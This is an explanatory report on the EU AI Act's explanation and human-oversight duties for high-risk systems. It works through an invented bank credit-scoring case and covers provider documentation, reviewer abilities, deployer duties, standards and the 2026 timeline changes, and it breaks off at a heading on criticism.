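# Explaining automated decisions under the EU AI Act, and using explanations in human review

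## What kinds of explanation does the AI Act ask for, and when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its requirements for an AI system depend on the risk the system poses. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, and imposes few or no duties on most software. Among permitted systems, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" ones, which include software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or asylum.

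According to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision treated someone unfairly. The Act addresses this at three points. The maker of a high-risk system must explain it to the organisation that uses it, the people who check the system's outputs must be able to interpret them, and a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation for reasons.

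### Who the parties are

Article 3 of the Act, whose amended text appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "provider" and "deployer". A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or for free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use.

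The affected person is the person the deployer makes a decision about. The Act uses the term "affected person" without defining it. It also has no single word for the reviewer, the person at the deployer who checks, confirms or overrides the system's output. The articles on the subject refer to the people to whom a deployer assigns "human oversight".

Take an invented case. A bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. Someone with a high income but no permanent job contract applies for a loan, and the model scores the application 0.50. The bank's threshold for approval is 0.60, so the result is a refusal, which a bank employee then reviews. The software company is the provider here, the bank is the deployer, the applicant is the affected person and the employee is the reviewer. (The formula behind the 0.50 can wait until the methods for explaining it.)

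One organisation can hold both roles. If the bank had built the model for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on a provider's obligations after a sale by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A bank would do the last of these if it bought a general text assistant, sold with a clear exclusion of credit decisions, and used it to rank loan applicants.

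### What makes a system high-risk

A system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first, based on product safety law, applies if the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. One example, from the Commission's overview, is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The other route, which matters more for decisions about people, is Annex III. It lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Being somewhere in one of these areas is not enough. As the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain, only the specific uses in the annex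 count, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it by a formal legal act. Among those uses are:

- evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score
- recruiting or selecting people for jobs
- evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits and services
- helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

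The credit entry covers only "natural persons", so it excludes software that scores companies from their balance sheets. On the Commission's reading, it also excludes a check on a business owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. The applicant in the invented case is borrowing for themselves, so the entry clearly covers the model that scored them.

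Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has to decide this before the system reaches the market. In the European Commission's view, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those same uses. If a provider splits a system into modules that each look harmless, the Commission would still treat them as one system where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It extends this to sets of AI agents that act together.

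Under the draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, a human check has "no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for. This applies even when the model only advises an employee who makes the decision. The Act requires human oversight of systems once they are classified as high-risk. The bank therefore cannot argue that its scoring model falls outside the rules because a person reviews its output.

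### The exemption for minor roles

Article 6(3) does let some Annex III systems out. The idea is that a system may work in a sensitive area and still have no material influence on the outcome of any decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the Commission illustrates at length:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might convert visa documents into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. If it starts to label documents as "useful" or "less useful", it no longer qualifies.
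- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished decision. A tool that proposes a substantially different decision does more than improve.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a quality check on benefit decisions that officials have already made.
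- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need. A recommendation on the case itself is not preparatory.

The type of human involvement can become relevant again at this stage, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished work.

The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. That seems right for any system that scores people. The Commission expects scoring or ranking to affect the assessment too broadly to count as a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case cannot count as preparatory.

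A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting from people's data whether they will repay a loan is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be.

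The Commission states this rule in the draft without arguing for it. The likely rationale is that the exemption exists for systems that don't affect the substance of a decision about a person, and profiling is itself a judgement about a person. Recital 53 of the Act accordingly treats profiling in the listed areas as a significant risk in any case. The rule can apply even to a tool that never assesses a job applicant. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's past hiring decisions, which might otherwise qualify for the exemption as pattern detection. If the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it profiles them and loses the exemption.

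The loan model fails on both counts. It scores the application, and it does so by evaluating the applicant's economic situation from personal data.

This classification matters because the Act's three explanation duties apply only to high-risk systems. The provider makes the first assessment, although it has an interest in the result. As a check, the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments to the Act simplified the registration but kept these duties.

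The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but it took comments on the draft until 23 July. No final version appears to have been published as of early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from late November, covers a different Commission draft, a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out, but mentions no final classification guidelines. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy writes that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence for that date. Details could still change, but the treatment of human involvement is unlikely to, since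 the Act ties classification to a system's purpose.

### The three explanations

The provider's explanation to the deployer comes first. Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. In the loan case, the bank needs to learn from the instructions what a score of 0.50 estimates, how accurate the model is, which kinds of borrower it is less reliable for, and what staff should not use it for. This information is about the system in general, so the provider can write it before anyone applies for a loan.

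The source code would be a poor substitute. In a model that learns from data, the code mostly specifies how training and scoring run. How the model treats a missing permanent contract depends on numerical weights learned from records of past loans. Even from the code and the weights together, a bank could not tell how often the model had been wrong in tests, or whether the provider had tested it on people with temporary contracts.

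The reviewer needs an explanation of a single output when deciding how to act on it. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, and can disregard or override it. The bank employee has to decide whether 0.50 is a sound basis for refusing this applicant, and it helps to know what lowered the score. If it was the missing contract, the employee can ask whether a high and steady income from temporary work should make up for it. Source code is of little use here because it is the same for every applicant, and the employee needs to know how the model used this applicant's data.

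The affected person's explanation comes last, after the decision. Article 86 gives people a right, under certain conditions, to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is meant to help them exercise their rights, for example by contesting the refusal. The explanation concerns more than the model, because the bank chose the 0.60 threshold and an employee reviewed the refusal and decided whether to let it stand. The provider's code need not include either fact, and few loan applicants could read it.

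Article 74(13) of the Act lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules, obtain source code on a reasoned request. The authority must need the code to assess compliance, and must first have exhausted testing and checks of the provider's documentation, or found them insufficient.

The Act contains no general duty to publish how a model works, but each explanation it requires depends on the one before. If the software company never told the bank that the model is unreliable for people without permanent contracts, the employee has less reason to doubt the 0.50, and the bank will probably repeat the model's mistake in good faith in its letter to the applicant.

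### When the duties start

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to product-related systems under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original Annex III date.

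The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the provider's duty to explain and the requirements for human oversight. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the postponement does not determine whether it already applies.

The European Parliament and Council gave practical reasons for changing the date. Technical standards, the guidance that might stand in for them, and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were all late. Both institutions reasoned that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance by more than was justified. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. These standards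 matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. By late October 2026, one standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development.

Business pressure also played a part. More than 110 EU-based companies were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP.

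For some systems the wait could be much longer. Article 111(2) contains a grace period for high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date: the Act applies to them only once their design changes significantly. The 2026 amendment clarifies that the grace period applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may go on selling identical units with no new obligations. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which should cover older software for benefits and asylum cases. Private lenders face no such end date. If the software company in the invented case sold its model early enough and does not significantly change the design, the bank could still be scoring applicants with it well after December 2027, without the instructions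 for use or the tools for its reviewer that the Act would otherwise require.

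## What must the provider of a high-risk system document and explain?

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must write technical documentation for the authorities that check compliance and give the deployer instructions for use. The provider must also build the system so that it keeps logs and so that deployers can interpret its output. Articles 11, 12 and 13 of the AI Act set out these duties. They don't entitle the bank in the loan case to see the technical documentation, so what it learns about the model depends on the instructions and on what the software displays.

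### Technical documentation and logs

Under Article 11, the provider must finish the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It has to contain enough for an authority to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, point 2(b) of the annex comes closest to an explanation of the model. It requires the provider to describe:

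- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom deployers will use the system
- what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the expected output and its quality
- any trade-offs the provider made in order to comply with the Act.

The optimisation target can affect who gets a loan. Suppose the software company trained its model to predict whether a borrower will ever pay an instalment late. The training data would then count a past borrower with irregular income as a failure if they sometimes paid a week late, even if they always paid in full. If the model instead predicted whether the bank would lose money, the same borrower would count as a success, and applicants without permanent contracts might well score higher.

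"Parameters" is an awkward word here because in machine learning it usually means the numerical weights that a model learns in training. Article 3 of the Act uses it that way when it defines training data. A large neural network can have billions of these weights, and nobody could describe the relevance of each. The more workable reading is that the provider must describe how much the different inputs matter. For the loan model, the provider would describe how much income and contract status influence scores across all applicants, but this would not explain why one applicant scored 0.50.

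Annex IV also requires an assessment of the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", so a provider that decides not to build an explanation tool should have an assessment on file that supports the decision. The test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign, must cover potentially discriminatory impacts as well as accuracy.

Small and medium-sized companies may supply all this in a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms, which EU law calls small mid-caps. Article 13 has no such option, so a start-up that sells a credit model must give the bank the same instructions as a large vendor would.

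Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, Article 12 does not expressly oblige the software company to log the applicant's data or the reasons the model arrived at 0.50.

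### What Article 13 requires

Article 13(1) is a rule about design. The provider must develop the system so that the way it works is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to make proper use of that output. The instructions for use come in the next two paragraphs of the article. They have to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. Article 13(3) lists what they must contain at a minimum, and three of its entries deal with interpreting outputs:

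- Point (b)(iv) covers, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".
- Point (b)(vii) covers, again "where applicable", "information to enable deployers to interpret the output".
- Point (d) covers the human oversight measures, including "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs".

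"Where applicable" weakens the first two entries, because the Act does not specify when they apply. If a system has no function for explaining its outputs, the provider can argue that (b)(iv) requires nothing, since there is no capability to describe. That argument is weaker for (b)(vii), because a bank needs some information to interpret any score. Point (d) has no such qualifier, but it covers only measures the provider has "put in place", and there might be none.

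Similarly, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", whereas the corresponding entry in Annex IV lacks those words. The software company might therefore record for the authorities that the model is less accurate for people without permanent contracts, but argue that it need not tell the bank. In the loan case this argument should fail, because Article 13(3)(b)(ii) separately requires the instructions to cover, without qualification, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy.

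The provider must also think about who will read the instructions. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of a deployer, and loan staff, for example, are unlikely to know much statistics.

### Good and poor instructions for the loan model

Both sets of instructions below are invented, including the figures. The references in the first column are to Article 13(3). Each version has an entry on every topic, so checking only the headings would not reveal the difference between them.

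| What the bank needs to know | Poor instructions | Good instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the score means (b)(vii) | The score reflects creditworthiness. | A higher score means that the model expects repayment to be more likely. Annex A shows how many past borrowers repaid at each score level. |
| How often the model is wrong (b)(ii) | Accuracy: 91%. | Of past borrowers who scored below 0.60, 25% repaid in full. Annex B gives the figures for other thresholds. |
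| Where it is less reliable (b)(ii) and (v) | Performance may vary between customer segments. | Of past borrowers without a permanent contract who scored below 0.60, 40% repaid in full. Only 6% of the test cases came from this group. |
| How it treats the input data (b)(vi) | Input data must be complete and accurate. | If the contract field is empty, the model assumes that there is no permanent contract. Check the field before you rely on a low score. |
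| What it can show about a single score (b)(iv) and (d) | The system uses explainable AI. | Next to each score, the screen shows how far income and contract status raised or lowered it. These figures describe the model's calculation. They are not evidence that the calculation is right. |
| What the score is not for (b)(i) and (iii) | Use responsibly and in line with applicable law. | Do not use the score to set interest rates. We have not tested it for that purpose. |

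The accuracy figure in the poor version is almost useless. If 91 out of 100 past borrowers repaid, a program that predicted repayment for everyone would also be 91% accurate. The good version states what share of people with low scores would have repaid, which is the figure relevant to a refusal. An employee who reads that this figure is 40% for people without permanent contracts has a definite reason to look again at one with a high income.

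Even with the good version, the provider should disclose that the figures come only from past borrowers. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If lenders used to reject most people without permanent contracts, the few they accepted were probably unusual, and the 40% may not hold for the rest.

### Whether the provider must explain each output

The good instructions describe software that shows reasons for every score. The Act's wording leaves room for disagreement over whether a provider must build that function, and whether it may sell a model so complex that nobody can follow how it reaches a result.

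The argument for such a duty starts from Article 13(1), which has no "where applicable". The provider must ensure that deployers can interpret the output, and deployers receive outputs one case at a time. On this reading, the list in Article 13(3) sets the minimum contents of a document and cannot reduce the design duty in Article 13(1). "Where applicable" would then exempt systems for which an explanation makes little sense, but would not let a provider avoid the duty by leaving the function out. Article 14 supports this up to a point, because the provider must supply the system in a way that lets reviewers interpret its output correctly. It would be odd if a provider could meet that requirement for a credit score while giving the reviewer only the number.

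However, Article 13 uses the word "explain" only once, in (b)(iv), which requires the provider to describe whatever explanatory capabilities the system has. That qualifier would be mostly unnecessary if every high-risk system had to explain each output. "Interpret" is also a weaker word than "explain". Doctors can interpret a thermometer reading without knowing how the thermometer works, if they know what the scale means and how far the reading may be off. Article 14 also refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that availability varies.

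Articles 11 to 14 do not rule out any type of model, including opaque ones. Annex IV requires the provider to document its trade-offs, which implies that it may make some, such as choosing a model that is more accurate but harder to interpret.

Article 13(1) also links the required degree of transparency to the obligations of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. The affected person's right to an explanation is outside that section, in Article 86, so a provider could argue that it has to give the bank enough information to supervise the model, but not material for a letter to a refused applicant. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose, but it is a fair reading of Article 13(1).

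Commentary from practitioners does not resolve the matter. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) is a guide by VDE, a German technology association that also sells compliance services. It says explainability "supports" transparency, which fits the narrower reading, but its conclusion describes Article 13 as "requiring clear explanations". The guide also borrows a definition of transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and data. This fits the Act poorly, since a bank could have full access to both and still be unable to interpret a score.

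The text does not seem to require an explanation of each output or ban opaque models. But what counts as "sufficiently transparent" depends on the use, and some uses may require information about individual outputs. Credit scoring is a likely example. The reviewer has to decide whether to trust one person's score, and error rates for a whole group give limited help with that. A provider that offers nothing about individual scores would need a convincing argument that reviewers can judge scores without that information. The Court of Justice could take a stricter or looser view, but it is unlikely to rule soon because the duty does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

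### How standards make the duties concrete

Technical standards are supposed to narrow this kind of uncertainty. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to draft standards on ten subjects, including logging, transparency and human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. Once a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act.

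A system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the Act, so the authorities have to show that it falls short. This presumption applies only to what the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, it can extend to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Article 12 calls only for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, gives an idea of how this wording becomes a procedure. The draft, whose opening pages appear in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose.

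The provider then works through questions about the harm that could result, including whether it would be irreversible. If it would be, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a discriminatory loan refusal qualifies. If the applicant lost a house because of the refusal, the harm might well be irreversible. Discrimination may only show up in statistics on many refusals, so the logs might have to last for years.

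This is more definite than Article 12, but its purpose is limited. A log could prove that the bank ran the correct version of the model on a personal loan without recording why the score was 0.50.

Much of the technical detail will come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that the draft incorporates by reference. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one links it to the Act.

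### Where the standards and guidelines stand

The Commission appears to have cited only one standard so far, EN 18286 on quality management. The decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its compliance work, so it is little help in deciding whether a credit score is interpretable.

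The standards that bear directly on explanation are the three parts of EN 18229, all still drafts:

- Part 1, on logging, went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. At this stage national standards bodies and others comment on a draft. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date.
- Part 2, on transparency, was still a draft when VDE wrote about it on 3 November 2026. No public enquiry appears to have opened.
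- Part 3, on human oversight, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the catalogue entry of the German standards body.

The committee has changed how it divides the work over time, so older references to these drafts can mislead. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a single draft on all three subjects. In March 2026, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still had transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, listed them separately.

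The split could affect the dispute over individual outputs. DIN's published table of contents for Part 3 includes clauses on output interpretation support and on what the instructions for use must contain. A provider may therefore find a concrete rule on what to show next to a score in Part 3 rather than in the part called "Transparency".

These standards are late. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have them available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. To speed up the work, they had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Skipping the vote saves months, but comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that people have already pointed out.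 Even if Part 1 appears in May 2027, the Commission still has to review it before the duties start to apply to credit scoring on 2 December. Part 2 will probably come later.

Some also object to leaving these choices to standards bodies at all, because they are private organisations whose documents will largely determine what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*,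 2026).

Guidelines could fill some of the gap. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. These are separate from its draft guidelines on classification. In the meantime, AESIA's guideline offers recommendations, but neither it nor the Commission's guidelines can give a provider the presumption of conformity.

A provider that has no harmonised standard to follow must describe in detail in its technical documentation how it met each requirement, and list any other standards it used. One option is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international specification on approaches to explainability. For the loan model, the software company would have to explain why it believes a bank employee can interpret a score of 0.50. The best evidence would be a test in which bank employees tried to interpret it.

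## What must the human reviewer be able to understand and do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In the loan case, such a risk remains even if the software company discloses that its model underrates people without permanent contracts, because disclosure does not correct their scores.

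Article 14 places duties on the software company, not on the bank employee. The company must supply the model in a form that lets the employee do certain things. Article 26 requires the bank to pick a suitable person and support them.

### The five abilities

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

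- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation in order to detect and address anomalies. The employee should know that the model is less reliable for people without permanent contracts. Someone should also be able to notice if scores drop for everyone after a software update, which is hard for an employee who sees only a few applications a day.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The Act stresses this for systems that inform or recommend human decisions, as the loan model does.
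- Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The employee needs to know what 0.50 estimates, and that the 0.60 threshold is the bank's choice. If the screen shows that the missing contract lowered the score, they should not take this as proof that the applicant is a bad risk.
- Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that turned every score below 0.60 into a final refusal, with no way to change the result, would fail here.
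- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a loan model, a safe state could mean that pending applications go to staff instead of ending in refusals. The employee may not need a button of their own if they can quickly reach someone who has one.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sorts these abilities into understanding and acting. The employee needs both, because if they can override a score but don't know that the model treats an empty contract field as "no permanent contract", they can only guess when to override it.

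The item on automation bias appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). It is weaker than the other items because it requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the bias, not that anyone reduces it.

### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system, and it matches a visitor's face to a list of banned people. One guard's confirmation is not enough for staff to turn the visitor away based on the match.

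The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could weaken protection in the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for biometric matches, so it allows a single reviewer for the loan refusal, which is based on a credit score.

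### Who puts oversight into practice

Article 14(3) divides oversight measures into two types, and a provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first type into the system, where technically feasible. In the loan software, these measures could include a warning when the contract field is empty and a button for overriding the score. The provider identifies the second type before sale, and the deployer carries them out. For instance, the software company might tell the bank to have an experienced employee review every low score for someone without a permanent contract.

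The provider therefore chooses the measures in both cases, although it may know little about the bank's staff or workload. Corrêa and colleagues object that this reduces the deployer to carrying out the provider's plan. They want the provider and deployer to discuss oversight before the system is first used, though the Act does not expressly require this.

Under Article 26(3), the deployer can organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's measures. This freedom means that oversight can be weak if the provider's instructions lack detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly oblige deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms. If the software company writes only "a person should check low scores", the bank can follow that instruction with very little effort.

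### The bank's duties under Article 26

Article 26(2) may partly supply what the instructions leave out. In Osborne Clarke's compilation of the amended text, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the bank, competence should include understanding the score and knowing how to assess income from temporary work. The employee has little authority if every override counts against their targets. The Act does not define "support", but it is hard to see how it could exclude time, since an employee with two minutes per file cannot check whether temporary jobs have brought in a steady income.

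The bank must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls the data. If its application form gives applicants no way to describe temporary work, the bank is probably responsible for fixing the form.

The bank must monitor the model in use on the basis of the instructions. If the bank has reason to think the model presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the model could qualify.

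Under a special rule, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The rule mentions only monitoring, so it probably does not replace the duties to suspend and report.

The bank must keep the model logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law provides otherwise. It must store them with the records that financial services law requires. Six months could be too short for an applicant who complains later, and even a complete log may not contain the reasons for the score.

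Under Article 26(11), the bank must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make the decision or assist with it. This duty does not extend to giving reasons. Employers must separately inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, such as staff it ranks for promotion. The employee who reviews loans operates the model but is probably not subject to it. If the bank used another high-risk system to evaluate their reviews, the employee would be subject to that system.

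### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 sets a broader training duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and were a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

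The softening of Article 4 matters less for the bank employee than for other staff, because Article 26(2) still requires the training needed for oversight. A general online course on AI could satisfy Article 4, but not Article 26(2) if the employee still could not interpret a score of 0.50. However, Article 26 does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so until then the softened Article 4 duty is the only one of the two in force.

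### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires the bank to assess how the model's use could affect fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer, including a private bank, that uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

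The assessment must describe how, when and how often the bank will use the model, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, how the bank implements human oversight, and what the bank will do if harm occurs. In the invented case, the bank should name people without permanent contracts as a group at risk, since the instructions contain figures on this group. The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and must update the assessment if the facts change.

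The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar exercise under the GDPR. This saves work, but the deployer must still complete the Article 27 assessment. The main limitation of Article 27 is that it requires deployers to describe their oversight but not to show that it works. The bank could accurately report that an employee reviews every refusal even if that employee has never overturned one.

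### Must the employee interpret every score?

Article 14 requires that the employee be able to interpret a score, but does not state that they must interpret every applicant's score. This seems deliberate, because legislators expressly required two people to verify every biometric match before anyone acts on it, and they wrote no such rule for credit scores.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish a person whose input is required for a decision from a person outside the process who can correct it. In their view, Article 14 is about the second role, so an overseer need not take part in every decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary on the Polish legal website In Principle, gives the example of software that decides on pay rises. The overseer might check only that the results as a whole maintain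 a set level of parity between groups.

The words "in any particular situation" limit this reading. Someone must be able to override any single score, so reviewing quarterly statistics is not enough on its own. But Article 14 probably does not stop the bank from sending out some refusals that nobody has examined. Data protection law, which has its own test for human involvement, may well prohibit this.

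If the bank requires the employee to confirm every refusal, the employee has both roles that Baum and Laux describe. The refusal cannot go out without them, and they are also supposed to judge the system with detachment. Clicking "confirm" fulfils the first role but is not oversight. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should also review the overall pattern of decisions. That person might notice, for example, that staff almost never override refusals of people without permanent contracts, which no single file would reveal.

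### Must the employee be able to catch errors?

Article 14 mentions detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but it sets no rate at which reviewers must spot wrong outputs. The best argument for a duty to catch errors relies on the word "effectively", which Laux and Ruschemeier argue makes effectiveness the legal standard. A warning about automation bias would then fall short if it left reviewers no more aware of the bias, even if the provider displayed the warning on every screen. By the same reasoning, oversight that never catches a mistake would not be effective.

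In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding levels. At the first, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, they detect bad outputs and decide whether to override them. At the third, they rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, ideally well enough that people and system together outperform either alone. Article 14 does not clearly require the third level.

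The opposing argument is that "enabled" refers to the conditions in which people work, not to their results. This is persuasive for some errors in the loan case. The employee can check the contract field against the applicant's documents, and can learn from the instructions if the model is unreliable for a whole group. But they cannot know whether this applicant would repay the loan.

On a sensible reading, the provider and the bank must therefore give the reviewer a realistic chance of catching the errors that a person could catch. A trained employee with enough time may still miss one without putting the bank in breach. But the oversight was not effective if nobody in that job could have noticed the error, for example because the screen hid the contract field or the bank allowed ten seconds per file. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

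A breach would be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely reveal automation bias, and that experiments in a particular workplace are expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the reviewers were told and how quickly they decided.

### Criticism, and the reply from proportionality

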